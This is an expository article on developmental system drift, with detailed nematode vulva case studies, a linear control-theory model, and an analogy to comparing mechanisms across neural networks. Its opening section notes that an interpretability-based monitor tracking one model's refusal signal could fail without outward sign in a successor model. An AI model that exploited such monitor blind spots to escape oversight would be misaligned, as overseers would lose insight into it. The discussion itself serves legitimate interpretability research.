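# Developmental system drift and the comparison of mechanisms across neural networks

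## What developmental system drift is and why it matters for comparing neural networks

Developmental system drift, or drift for short, occurs when related species keep the same trait but the genetic mechanism behind it diverges. For example, two species of worm can grow the same organ, inherited from a common ancestor, yet respond differently when an experimenter disables the same gene in each. Most of what biologists know about how bodies develop comes from a handful of laboratory species, and drift limits how far they can extend that knowledge to other species.

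Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a similar problem. Suppose a team has worked out how one language model refuses dangerous requests, and the developer then releases a newer model that refuses the same requests. The team cannot tell from this behaviour alone whether the new model uses the same mechanism. If it does not, a monitor that reads the old mechanism's internal signal could fail with no outward sign.

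No published work seems to have applied the biology of drift to this question in detail, though several authors compare networks with evolving organisms in passing. The comparison between a drifting genetic mechanism and a changing network mechanism is an inference from two separate literatures, and it can fail wherever organisms and networks differ.

### The same question about models and about species

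A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps. A language model, for example, repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Nobody designs the mechanism that results, so researchers have to look for it afterwards, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

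They usually look for a circuit. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. An edge joins two components when the output of one contributes to the input of the other. The algorithm is the sequence of computations the circuit performs, described without saying which components perform them.

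Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no coherent theory of what justifies extending a claim about one model's circuit to a different model. Trott defines a model as a particular architecture with particular initial weights and training data, and researchers have no agreed way of choosing a representative sample of models. A plain-language companion piece, Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives an imaginary example in which a researcher studies Pythia-14m, a very small public language model, and finds that attention heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun. If someone retrained the model from different random weights, there would be basically no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do that job again, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.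 Any claim that carries over has to be looser, for instance that some heads in roughly that part of the network do the job.

The evidence so far is mixed. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites signs of continuity, including similar mechanisms in Transformers and Mamba, two quite different designs of language model. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) cites attempts to carry "directions" (patterns of internal activity that researchers can add or remove to change behaviour) from one model family to another, which often worked no better than using a random direction. Its own experiments were more successful, using a linear map fitted between the internal activity of two models to carry over a direction that governs refusal. Control directions had at most 1% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction, so the transfer was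 specific to the refusal direction, and the paper treats it as evidence that the two mechanisms correspond.

Biologists face the same question whenever they extend a result from a model organism, a species such as the fruit fly or the mouse that laboratories study intensively because it is easy to breed and manipulate. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein. Some of these proteins bind to DNA near other genes and turn their activity up or down. Genes that control one another in this way form a gene regulatory network, and these networks shape the body as the embryo develops. Mutations, which are changes in the DNA, supply new variants, and selection makes a variant more common when its carriers leave more offspring. A conserved trait is one that related species have kept from their common ancestor, but the gene regulatory network behind it may have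 changed.

### How the term arose

True and Haag (2001) coined the term in *Developmental system drift and flexibility in evolutionary trajectories*. It describes traits that two species inherited from a common ancestor but that have "diverged in their morphogenetic or gene regulatory underpinnings", which they found in case after case. They grant that it is reasonable to assume these underpinnings stay the same, since keeping a complex solution is simpler than repeatedly reinventing it.

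One of their cases concerns how flies become male or female. In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, a gene called *Sex-lethal* is active in females and starts female development. The housefly has the same gene, and its protein is 83% identical to the fruit fly's. But in the housefly the gene is active in both sexes, and when experimenters switched on the housefly version in fruit flies, it had no effect on the genes that *Sex-lethal* normally controls. The gene therefore probably plays no part in determining a housefly's sex. A biologist who had only the fruit fly experiments and the housefly's DNA sequence could easily have concluded that it does.

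True and Haag called drift "apparently ubiquitous", a strong claim to base on cases selected because they showed drift. In *Understanding developmental system drift*, McColgan and DiFrisco (2024) had two more decades of examples to review, from insects, vertebrates, worms, plants and yeast. They say more cautiously that drift may be pervasive but that its exact frequency is unknown.

The observation is much older than the name. The English embryologist Gavin de Beer argued in a 1938 essay that the genes controlling a structure can change by substitution, addition or loss until "few or none of their original members" remain. *Homology and Heterochrony* (Brigandt 2006) sets out the evidence he relied on. Fruit flies that lack the normal form of a gene called *eyeless* can still form eyes, apparently because other genes "deputize" for it. De Beer also gave examples of one gene affecting structures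 that have no common origin. He concluded from both kinds of evidence that sameness of structure and sameness of genes have to be established separately. He could not explain how different genes produce the same organ, a question he raised in 1938 and described as still unanswered in 1971, the year before he died.

The term "phenogenetic drift" comes from a 2000 paper by Kenneth Weiss and Stephanie Fullerton, and McColgan and DiFrisco treat it as a synonym for developmental system drift. In *Phenogenetic drift*, Weiss (2014) explains the idea with a brick house that remains the same house after every brick is replaced. The analogy is only partly helpful, because a replacement brick has the same position and function as the old one, while drift can also change which genes are connected to which, as the *Sex-lethal* case shows.

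### Genetic drift, robustness and other near neighbours

Developmental system drift is easy to confuse with genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of gene variants in a finite population. Each generation receives a limited sample of the previous generation's genes, so some variants become more common or rarer by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* lists it among the main factors of evolution, alongside selection, mutation and migration. As McColgan and DiFrisco point out, genetic drift happens to genes whether or not any trait stays the same. Developmental system drift concerns the relation between genes and a trait, and researchers can detect it only by comparing lineages.

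Genetic drift can be one cause of developmental system drift, but researchers' views have shifted on whether it is the usual one. True and Haag thought the word "drift" apt because, they wrote, chance and not selection determines how the details change, though elsewhere in the same paper they allow that differences in selection may often drive the process. McColgan and DiFrisco hold that selection can also produce developmental system drift, when a change that is useful for one trait disturbs another and further changes then repair the damage. In most known cases nobody has established whether chance or selection was responsible, so the name should not be taken to identify the cause.

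Robustness is the stability of a trait under genetic or environmental disturbance. It is a property of a single system, so an experimenter can measure it in one species, whereas drift is an outcome of evolution and can be seen only by comparing at least two lineages. Robustness can make drift easier, since a system that tolerates mutations can accumulate them, but a robust system need not diverge. McColgan and DiFrisco also note that drift by selection and repair requires a trait that is not robust to the genetic change in question.

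By analogy, the distinction seems to carry over to neural networks. If a researcher removes a component from one model and the model still works, that model is robust to losing the component. Finding out whether a second model uses a different mechanism requires studying the second model.

Neuroscientists use a similar phrase, representational drift, for a different phenomenon. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses it for lasting change in the neural activity that represents a task, within one brain or one artificial network, while performance on the task stays level. Unlike developmental system drift, it involves no second lineage or inherited trait. The practical consequence can look much the same, however. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, a simplified kind that mathematicians can analyse exactly, and lets the weights change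 at random among settings that all compute the same function. A decoder fitted to the network's original internal activity soon stopped working, although the network's output had not changed.

### Changes of parts and changes of degree

McColgan and DiFrisco distinguish two forms of drift. Qualitative drift changes which genes are involved, while quantitative drift keeps the same genes but changes their expression levels, their timing or the way they regulate one another.

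The backbone is an example of the qualitative form. It develops from a row of segments in the vertebrate embryo, and a "clock" of genes that switch on and off in rhythm marks out the boundaries between them. In a 2011 study that McColgan and DiFrisco review, Krol and colleagues identified networks of 40 to 100 of these genes in the mouse, the chicken and the zebrafish. The three networks shared only the counterparts of two genes, *Hes1* and *Hes5*. The review's example of the quantitative form is a comparison of the fruit fly and the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, which both use a set of early patterning genes called gap genes. The activity patterns of these genes differ between the two species at first but become very similar by the time the embryo begins to fold into layers. This case is mixed, because the quantitative differences compensate for a qualitative one, a change in what the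 mother supplies to the egg. McColgan and DiFrisco expect most real cases to combine both forms.

The backbone example also shows that whether animals share a mechanism depends on the level of description. The individual clock genes differ almost completely across the three animals, but the same three signalling pathways (Notch, FGF and Wnt) have kept their roles in all of them.

Similarly, circuits with different structures can implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested the common assumption that structurally different circuits must be different mechanisms. The study used a simple task, copying a sequence of text, and varied only how common the copied tokens (words or pieces of words) had been in the training data. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure, but parts found for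 one frequency range worked broadly for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeating the extraction within a single frequency range also gave varying circuits, so some of the apparent diversity came from the search method, which picks one of several adequate descriptions.

The biologists' distinction between qualitative and quantitative drift maps straightforwardly onto neural networks only where one network began from another's weights. Qualitative drift would be a change in which components perform a function, and quantitative drift a change in those components' weights. These definitions require identifying the same component in both networks. Biologists can usually trace a gene across species by its sequence, but Trott's heads are numbered arbitrarily and have no such identity across separate training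 runs.

### Saphra's evolutionary view of interpretability

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra has made the best-known case for bringing evolutionary thinking to neural networks, and her claim is broader than any about drift. She first made it in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The title is a jibe at methods that examine only the finished model and ignore how training produced it. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, replacing biology with AI and evolution with stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights during training.

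Saphra's main worry is that a conspicuous structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop such neurons from forming. She argues that switching a neuron off in the finished model is also an incomplete test, because the damage may come from the neuron's interactions with the rest of the network and reveal little about what the neuron itself does. She therefore wants researchers to repeat their analyses on intermediate checkpoints from training. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should tend to appear together. In one type of language model, she and her colleagues saw a particular internal structure form just before the model improved sharply on some difficult points of grammar.

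The essay concedes that gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution" and that causal claims still require interventions. Others share its general outlook. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) borrows the same line from Dobzhansky and suggests that a theory of learning could have the same role for neural networks that evolution has in biology. Chris Olah's rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* compares studying several networks to comparative anatomy and studying training to developmental anatomy.

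Saphra looks to a model's training history to explain why it works the way it does. Drift raises the question of whether two models that behave alike also work alike. Their training histories are useful evidence but can't settle this, because two models could reach the same mechanism by different routes. The vestigial structures Saphra describes can also mislead the comparison. If an older model still contains one that its successor has lost, a list of their parts will show a difference even though the parts that produce the behavior are the same.

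## One organ built in different ways: the nematode vulva

The vulva is the opening through which a nematode, or roundworm, lays eggs and mates. It is one of the defining examples of drift, mainly because biologists can study its development closely in two distantly related species. In both, they can delete single genes, kill single cells with a laser and follow what the remaining cells do. According to *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space* (2010), a worm whose vulval cells depart from the normal pattern can leave fewer offspring and may be unable to mate with males. Biologists would therefore expect stabilising selection, which keeps a trait near an intermediate optimum, to limit changes in the organ.

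### Vulva development in *Caenorhabditis elegans*

The standard account of how the vulva develops comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. *The Signaling Network Controlling C. elegans Vulval Cell Fate Patterning* (Shin and Reiner, 2018) reviews the experiments behind it. A young larva has a row of twelve skin cells along its belly, which biologists number P1.p to P12.p from head to tail. Development varies so little between individuals that a researcher can find P6.p in any larva and know what it will normally become.

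In the first larval stage, P1.p, P2.p and P9.p to P11.p merge into a large skin cell with many nuclei, while P12.p goes on to form part of the rectum. The gene *lin-39* stops the six middle cells, P3.p to P8.p, from merging too. These six are the vulval precursor cells. All six can build the vulva, but normally only P5.p, P6.p and P7.p do. If a researcher destroys those three, P3.p, P4.p and P8.p can form a normal vulva in their place (Sommer, 1997, *Evolutionary changes of developmental mechanisms in the absence of cell lineage alterations*).

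Which cells form the vulva depends on the anchor cell, a single cell in the gonad close to P6.p. In the third larval stage, the anchor cell releases LIN-3, a protein of the epidermal growth factor (EGF) family. (By convention, *lin-3* is the gene and LIN-3 the protein it encodes.) LIN-3 binds to a receptor on nearby precursor cells and sets off a chain of reactions inside them. The chain runs through the protein Ras and the enzyme MAP kinase, and ends by inactivating LIN-1, a protein that otherwise keeps vulval genes switched off. P6.p is closest to the anchor cell and takes the primary (1°) fate. A fate is a set programme of cell divisions together with the kind of tissue that results. P6.p produces eight cells, which form the inner part of the vulva.

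Ras activity also makes P6.p produce proteins called Deltas, which act on P5.p and P7.p through a receptor called Notch. Notch signalling promotes the secondary fate (2°) in these neighbours and weakens their Ras signalling, which keeps them from taking the primary fate. P5.p and P7.p each produce seven cells, which form the front and back of the vulva. The three cells that build the organ therefore have the pattern 2°–1°–2°. P3.p, P4.p and P8.p take the tertiary fate (3°) and usually divide once and merge into the skin.

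The system has a good deal of redundancy, meaning that if one part fails, another can often do its job. For example, an intermediate dose of LIN-3 can itself induce the secondary fate, so P5.p and P7.p have two routes to it. Félix (2007), in *Cryptic quantitative evolution of the vulva intercellular signaling network in Caenorhabditis*, points out that halving the dose of the *lin-3* gene does not change the pattern, and neither does a mutation that cuts Ras activity about tenfold. Another family of signalling proteins, the Wnts, has supporting roles. Wnt signalling keeps *lin-39* active before induction and orients the divisions of P7.p so that the back of the vulva mirrors the front. It may also help EGF to induce the vulva, though biologists have disputed this.

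### Wnt signalling in *Pristionchus pacificus*

*Pristionchus pacificus* belongs to a different nematode family from *C. elegans*. *Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk in Nematode Vulva Induction* (Wang and Sommer, 2011) cites an estimate, based on more than a thousand genes, that the two species' last common ancestor lived 250 to 420 million years ago. The *P. pacificus* vulva still develops from P5.p, P6.p and P7.p, and these cells take the same 2°–1°–2° pattern. Biologists regard the organ and its precursor cells as homologous, meaning both species inherited them from that ancestor.

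The two vulvas differ in some details. P6.p produces six cells in *P. pacificus* instead of eight, and the finished opening is a round pore instead of a slit. *P. pacificus* also has fewer cells that could form the vulva, because P1.p to P4.p and P9.p to P11.p die early in development. P8.p survives but never divides.

A simple experiment makes the two mechanisms look alike. If a researcher destroys the cells that give rise to the gonad, neither species forms a vulva, so in both the gonad seems to supply the signal. But the signals are different. Tian and colleagues (2008), in *Wnt Signaling Induces Vulva Development in the Nematode Pristionchus pacificus*, studied *P. pacificus* worms with deletions in five genes of the Wnt pathway and found that Wnt signalling induces the vulva. Wang and Sommer's table sets such mutants side by side:

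| Genes lost in *P. pacificus* | Worms examined | Normal vulva | Too few cells induced | No vulva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *egl-20* | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *lin-18* | 43 | 93% | 5% | 0% |
| *mom-2* | 56 | 83% | 11% | 0% |
| *mom-2* and *lin-18* | 62 | 2% | 35% | 39% |
| *mom-2*, *lin-18* and *egl-20* | 52 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| *bar-1* | 118 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Most of the worms missing from a row had a different defect, a wrongly oriented P7.p.

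The genes *mom-2* and *egl-20* encode Wnt proteins, and *lin-18* encodes a receptor. Worms that lack only one of the three are mostly normal, but those that lack both *mom-2* and *lin-18* induce an average of 1.3 cells instead of 3. The redundancy comes partly from two sources of Wnt, since the anchor cell makes MOM-2 and cells in the tail make EGL-20.

Nothing compensates for the loss of *bar-1*, which encodes a β-catenin, a protein that relays Wnt signals inside the receiving cell. The precursor cells of the mutant worms survive but remain undivided in the skin, as they do after the gonad is removed, so induction has failed. In *C. elegans*, Wang and Sommer describe an earlier failure, in which the loss of *bar-1* causes precursor cells to fuse with the skin before induction can begin.

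These results show that *P. pacificus* needs Wnt signalling to induce its vulva. They are weaker evidence that EGF no longer plays any role, because none of the mutants in the table lacks a part of the EGF pathway. Since Wnt signalling may also contribute to induction in *C. elegans*, the two species could differ in which signal contributes more, without one having completely replaced the other.

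### A conserved receptor with the opposite effect

Biologists at first wrongly concluded that Wnt signalling represses vulva formation in *P. pacificus*. In 2005 Zheng and colleagues reported that worms with a damaged *lin-17* gene formed vulval tissue even without a gonad. LIN-17 is a Frizzled receptor, and these receptors normally pass Wnt signals on to the cell. If LIN-17 did so here, the excess vulval tissue in the damaged worms implied that Wnt signals repress the vulva. Félix accepted this reasoning in a commentary, *An inversion in the wiring of an intercellular signal*, on the ground that Wnts activate their receptors in every known system. Zheng and colleagues also found some supporting evidence. When they used synthetic molecules to block *bar-1* or either of two Wnt genes in worms whose *lin-17* was already weakened, vulval tissue again formed without a gonad.

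The deletion mutants overturned this interpretation. Worms without *bar-1* have no vulva, and deleting *egl-20* from *lin-17* mutants removes their excess vulval tissue. EGL-20 must therefore promote vulva formation, and LIN-17 must inhibit it. Researchers could correctly identify LIN-17 as a Wnt receptor from its gene sequence, but they could not infer this reversed role from the sequence or from *C. elegans*, where losing *lin-17* misorients P7.p but does not affect induction.

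Wang and Sommer proposed that LIN-17 captures EGL-20 near the tail, where both are present, so that little EGL-20 reaches the precursor cells in the middle of the body. To test this, they used heat shock to make worms produce EGL-20 throughout the body, in a strain whose front skin cells (P1.p to P4.p), the furthest from the tail, did not die as they normally would. On average, these cells formed vulval tissue in about 25% of the heat-shocked worms, and in none of 32 worms without the added gene. Wang and Sommer also restored LIN-17 to *lin-17* mutants in the tail region only, which reduced the excess vulval tissue. Both results fit the proposal, and the second also indicates that the capture takes place in the tail region.

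The receptor LIN-18 has changed too, which Wang and Sommer discovered by accident. While searching for worms with extra vulval tissue, they found a mutant whose *lin-17* gene had lost its stop signal, which added 17 amino acids to the end of the protein. In 96% of these worms, P8.p also formed vulval tissue. The added stretch contained a short motif of a kind that binds to SH3 domains, docking sites found in many signalling proteins. Wang and Sommer then looked for similar motifs in other Wnt receptors and found three in the LIN-18 of *P. pacificus*. The *C. elegans* LIN-18 is otherwise very similar but has only one weak match.

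To find out what the motifs do, Wang and Sommer put altered copies of *lin-18* into worms that lacked both *mom-2* and *lin-18*. An unaltered copy restored a normal vulva in 25% of the worms in one line and 45% in another. The figure rose above 64% in four of five lines when the first motif was destroyed, and exceeded 50% in two of three when the third was destroyed. Destroying the second motif brought no improvement. The first and third motifs therefore seem to restrain signalling, probably by binding an inhibitor that LIN-18 releases when EGL-20 arrives. On this account, the lengthened LIN-17 causes extra vulval tissue by drawing the inhibitor away. Wang and Sommer had not identified the inhibitor, so this part of the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

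The change in LIN-17 does not fit neatly into either qualitative or quantitative drift. It is quantitative by McColgan and DiFrisco's definition, because the same gene is still involved, but a reversal of sign is a larger difference than the word "quantitative" suggests.

### The loss of *lin-39* in the two species

The same team had already shown that matching defects can also be misleading. In *The Homeotic Gene lin-39 and the Evolution of Nematode Epidermal Cell Fates*, Eizinger and Sommer (1997) isolated *P. pacificus* mutants that had no vulva and traced the defect to *lin-39*. *C. elegans* also lacks a vulva when it loses this gene. Someone who compared only the gene and the missing organ would have wrongly concluded that *lin-39* works the same way in both worms.

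In *lin-39* mutants, the precursor cells merge into the skin in *C. elegans* but die in *P. pacificus*. In each species, the same thing normally happens to the cells in front of and behind them. So *lin-39* sets the middle of the row apart in both worms, but it does this by preventing merging in *C. elegans* and cell death in *P. pacificus*.

In *The Pristionchus HOX gene Ppa-lin-39 inhibits programmed cell death*, Sommer, Eizinger and colleagues (1998) then asked whether *lin-39* does more for the vulva of *P. pacificus* than keep the precursor cells alive. They isolated mutants in *ced-3*, a gene needed for programmed cell death, and bred worms that lacked both *ced-3* and *lin-39*. The precursor cells survived and formed a working vulva, so *P. pacificus* can induce a vulva without *lin-39* as long as these cells stay alive.

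*C. elegans* cannot form a vulva without *lin-39* activity during induction. Other researchers had carried its larvae past the early stage with a copy of the gene that they could switch on by heat. If the gene was inactive later, when the EGF signal arrived, no vulva formed. Researchers could not have seen this second difference between the species in the original mutants, because the precursor cells had merged or died before induction began.

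The genes that *lin-39* controls have diverged as well. In *C. elegans*, *lin-39* acts on *eff-1*, which makes cells fuse, through *egl-18* and *elt-6*. Yi and Sommer, in *The pax-3 gene is involved in vulva formation in Pristionchus pacificus*, identify a different target, *pax-3*, in *P. pacificus*.

### Hidden differences among closer relatives

Species much more closely related to *C. elegans* also differ, though usually in the strength of signals rather than in which signals they use. Félix (2007) examined species of the genus *Caenorhabditis*, which all share the same pattern of fates across P4.p to P8.p. Because undisturbed worms showed almost no differences, she killed the anchor cell with a laser at various times during induction to cut the EGF signal short, and recorded what P6.p became.

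Among worms that formed vulval tissue, P6.p took the primary fate in 59% of 33 *C. elegans*, the secondary fate in 72% of 37 *C. briggsae*, and no vulval fate in 73% of 37 *C. remanei*. The *C. remanei* result was odd because P5.p and P7.p, on either side of P6.p, did form vulval tissue. Félix suspected that P6.p had received enough LIN-3 to send its Delta signal but too little to take a vulval fate itself. When she killed P6.p together with the anchor cell, the neighbouring cells became vulval in only 36% of cases, compared with 96% when P6.p was intact, which supports her explanation.

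The two species also responded differently to excess LIN-3. In *C. briggsae*, a mild excess made P5.p take the primary fate alongside P6.p, so Notch signalling had failed to prevent this. In *C. elegans*, P5.p and P7.p kept to the secondary fate, even when the added gene was the *C. briggsae* version of *lin-3*. The difference probably lies in how the cells respond to LIN-3, not in the *lin-3* gene.

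Félix reproduced some of these differences by altering *C. elegans*. A mutation that weakens Raf, a protein in the Ras pathway, made the worm's response to the loss of the anchor cell more like that of *C. briggsae*. Removing an inhibitor of Notch signalling partly reproduced the pattern of *C. remanei*. Neither change had much visible effect on an undisturbed vulva. Small changes are therefore enough to produce such differences, though the experiments do not identify the mutations that separated the species in nature. Félix leaves open whether the natural changes were neutral or resulted from selection on another function of the Ras pathway, such as smell or defence against disease.

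Hoyos and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative variation in autocrine signaling and pathway crosstalk*, turned the same idea into a computer model. They kept the connections between the EGF and Notch pathways fixed and varied only their strengths. Biologists had debated whether EGF acts on P6.p, which then signals to its neighbours, or whether a gradient of EGF assigns all the fates directly. Depending on the connection strengths, the same network could produce the pattern by either mechanism or by both at once, and different settings reproduced the experimental results from four *Caenorhabditis* species. A model with many adjustable strengths can fit a lot of data, so it matters that the researchers also confirmed some of its predictions by experiment, including how isolated precursor cells behave.

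Even the DNA that controls *lin-3* has changed within the genus. *C. elegans* needs three short control sites near the gene to activate it properly in the anchor cell. According to *Evolutionary Change in Gut Specification in Caenorhabditis* (2023), *C. angaria* has only one of the three, which is sufficient.

Sommer compared *P. pacificus* with members of six other genera in its family and found that the same three cells formed the vulva in all of them, through nearly identical divisions. Killing cells revealed differences between species in what each cell could do. In two of the species, P8.p could replace a missing vulval cell at any early stage, while in *P. pacificus* it loses this ability within hours of hatching. After the gonad was removed, eight of nine *Diplogaster maupasi* worms still formed some vulva-like tissue, but none of ten *P. pacificus* worms did.

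*Oscheius tipulae* is more closely related to *C. elegans* than *P. pacificus* is, but belongs to another genus. If the anchor cell dies partway through induction, P5.p, P6.p and P7.p all take the secondary fate, so P6.p evidently needs a later signal to take the primary fate. Geneticists have also screened this species by causing random mutations and searching the descendants for vulval defects. Félix reports that the need for Ras signalling appears to be conserved, but that the screens revealed no sign of signalling between neighbouring precursor cells. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because a screen that disables one gene at a time can miss a redundant signal, as it would have missed most of the Wnt genes in *P. pacificus*.

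### Chance, selection or constraint

It is hard to tell from only a few species whether these changes follow any rule. In *Trends, Stasis, and Drift in the Evolution of Nematode Vulva Development*, Kiontke, Barrière and colleagues (2007) compared more than 40 characteristics of vulva development in 51 species of the group that includes *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus*. They mapped the results onto a family tree they had built from three genes to infer when each characteristic changed and in which direction.

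All the species had the 2°–1°–2° pattern, but much of the development behind it varied. Of the 41 characteristics with enough data, 15 had never changed, while the other 26 had changed at least 92 times in total. If each variant had arisen only once, 37 changes would have been enough. Many of the changes must therefore have been convergent, meaning that separate lineages acquired the same variant independently, or returns to an earlier state.

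In the group's common ancestor, several gonad cells induced the vulva. In two lineages, this role narrowed to the anchor cell alone, and two lineages later reversed the change. In another set of species, the vulva now forms without the gonad. The tree also shows that only *Caenorhabditis* species have a P6.p cell that settles on its primary fate early, without a later signal from the anchor cell. The textbook mechanism is therefore recent and rather unusual.

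Kiontke and colleagues reasoned that if characteristics evolved by chance alone, they would change in all directions and often change back, whereas selection or some other constraint would make the same change recur and its reverse rare. They found many one-way trends. For example, the descendants of the vulval precursor cells lost a round of division 15 times and never regained one, and the rear ovary disappeared six times and never returned.

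The divisions of P4.p and P8.p, by contrast, increased in some lineages and decreased in others. These cells join the skin, not the vulva, so their number probably matters little. The source of the inducing signal also showed no clear bias. The paper's summary classifies these two characteristics as unbiased and all the others as biased. Its discussion gives a less definite count, with two or three characteristics that may have changed at random and twelve with a clear bias.

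Kiontke and colleagues concluded that selection or constraint, and not chance, governs most drift in the vulva. Their position is closer to True and Haag's emphasis on chance than it seems, because they class a process as deterministic whenever selection or constraint limits it, even if genetic drift has a part in it. For example, if mutations often removed a cell division but almost never restored one, and the number of divisions did not affect the worm's fitness, genetic drift would produce a trend toward fewer divisions without any selection for it. The biased patterns are therefore evidence against chance acting on an unlimited range of possibilities, but not against chance acting on the variants that mutation supplies.

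The *Oscheius* screens are evidence that this supply is uneven. They produced many mutants with altered divisions of the cells that take the tertiary fate, whereas comparable mutants are scarce in *Caenorhabditis*. The same divisions have changed during the evolution of *Oscheius* but stayed constant in *Caenorhabditis*. These divisions are one of the characteristics that seemed to change at random, yet their evolution appears to depend on how readily mutation can alter them.

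Kiontke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing species cannot fully separate selection from constraint. They suggest looking for cases in which lineages reached the same state in different ways, because a shared constraint is then a less likely explanation. Their best candidate is the repeated reduction in the number of cells able to form a vulva. In *C. briggsae*, P3.p loses this ability by merging early into the skin, while in the family of *P. pacificus* it dies. They also tried statistical tests of bias but judged them unreliable. Some of the characteristics they studied depend on others, so the biased ones cannot all be counted as independent results. An unbiased pattern is also ambiguous, because selection that changes direction over time could produce reversals.

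The study is also limited as evidence against True and Haag because they were writing about genes, while it mostly compares cells, divisions and the timing of signals. Biologists knew the signalling molecules in only a few of the 51 species. When Kiontke and colleagues wrote, *C. elegans* and *O. tipulae* were the only species in which experiments had shown that the EGF pathway induces the vulva. Both belong to the same main branch of the tree, and *P. pacificus*, which uses a Wnt signal, belongs to the neighbouring branch. This is too little evidence to show which signal the common ancestor of the two branches relied on, or whether selection favoured the change from one to the other.

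## How a mechanism can change while its result stays the same

Either chance or selection can drive developmental system drift. In the neutral route, genetic changes that don't disturb the trait accumulate by chance. In the compensatory route, one change damages the trait, and selection favors later changes that repair the damage.

### Neutral replacement and compensation

The neutral route usually depends on redundancy. Suppose that protein P switches on a gene that the embryo needs, and that a mutation creates a site where protein Q can switch on the same gene. Either protein can now activate the gene, so a later mutation that destroys P's site does no harm. If that mutation spreads through one species by genetic drift, while a related species loses Q's site, the two species will control the same gene with different proteins, even though none of their ancestors had a defective trait. McColgan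 and DiFrisco add that slightly harmful mutations can spread in the same way if selection is too weak to remove them.

The compensatory route starts with pleiotropy, where one gene affects two traits, A and B. Selection favours a new form of B, and the shared gene changes to produce it. This disturbs A, whose old form was the best one, so selection favours any mutation that restores it. Suppose A depends on the shared gene's activity multiplied by the sensitivity of the cells that respond to it. If the activity doubles from 1 to 2, halving the sensitivity from 1 to 0.5 restores A exactly. A related species whose B never changed has the same A, but with both numbers still at 1. McColgan and DiFrisco cite studies of mice and fruit flies that found many offsetting pairs of this general kind, in which a change in a gene's own control DNA cancels a change in the proteins that act on it.

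The neutral route therefore requires a trait that is robust to the mutations involved, while the compensatory route requires one that is not. Restoring a single ancestral part should have different effects in the two cases. Restoring a species' lost P site should have little effect, since Q already performs the same function, but restoring the compensated species' old sensitivity of 1 would double trait A.

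McColgan and DiFrisco predict that neutral drift will be faster in small populations and where selection is weak, and that its extent will grow with the mutation rate and the time since two species separated. Compensation can go as fast as selection changes trait B, and they cite simulations in which it was much faster than neutral drift. But the comparison depends on how the modeller builds the network. In a 2007 model by Johnson and Porter, mechanisms diverged when selection pushed a trait in one direction but not when it held the trait steady. Van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans attribute this to the model's inflexible wiring, which did not let a gene switch freely among several regulators (*System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*, 2026).

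It is hard to tell afterwards which route a species took. Geneticists can look for traces of selection by comparing mutations that alter a protein with mutations in the same gene that do not. But this test works only on DNA that encodes proteins, and much drift occurs in the control regions outside it. One-way trends like those Kiontke and colleagues found in the vulva are not decisive either.

### Equivalent mechanisms in a linear model

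Both routes require that more than one mechanism can produce the same result. Schiffman and Ralph (2021), in *System drift and speciation*, showed that this is always true in a simple mathematical model of a gene network. They borrowed the result from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how machines and circuits behave.

The model describes a network of n molecules by two equations:

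dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the list of the molecules' concentrations, measured from their starting levels, u is the input from the environment, and y is the trait. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the strength with which molecule j regulates molecule i. It is positive if j raises the production of i and negative if j lowers it. B describes how the input affects each molecule, and C describes how the molecules combine to make the trait. Selection acts on x only through its effect on y.

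If the network receives a brief pulse of input at time zero, its output afterwards is CeᴬᵗB. The model is linear, so its response to any longer input is the sum of its responses to a series of pulses. Two networks with the same CeᴬᵗB therefore respond identically to every input.

Now take any invertible matrix V, meaning one whose effect another matrix, V⁻¹, can undo. Replace A with VAV⁻¹, B with VB and C with CV⁻¹. The new response is

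CV⁻¹ · VeᴬᵗV⁻¹ · VB = CeᴬᵗB

because each V⁻¹ cancels the V next to it. An engineer would call this a change of coordinates and might regard it as a new description of the same machine. In a cell it is a physical difference, because each entry of x is the amount of a particular molecule and each entry of A is the strength of a particular interaction.

A network of two molecules is enough to show what follows. In the original network, A has −1 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 1). Written out, this is

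dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + u

y = x₁ + x₂

Each molecule receives the pulse, decays at its own rate without affecting the other, and adds to the trait, so the output is e⁻ᵗ + e⁻²ᵗ.

Let V have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The rewired network is then

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₂ + 2u

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + u

y = x₁

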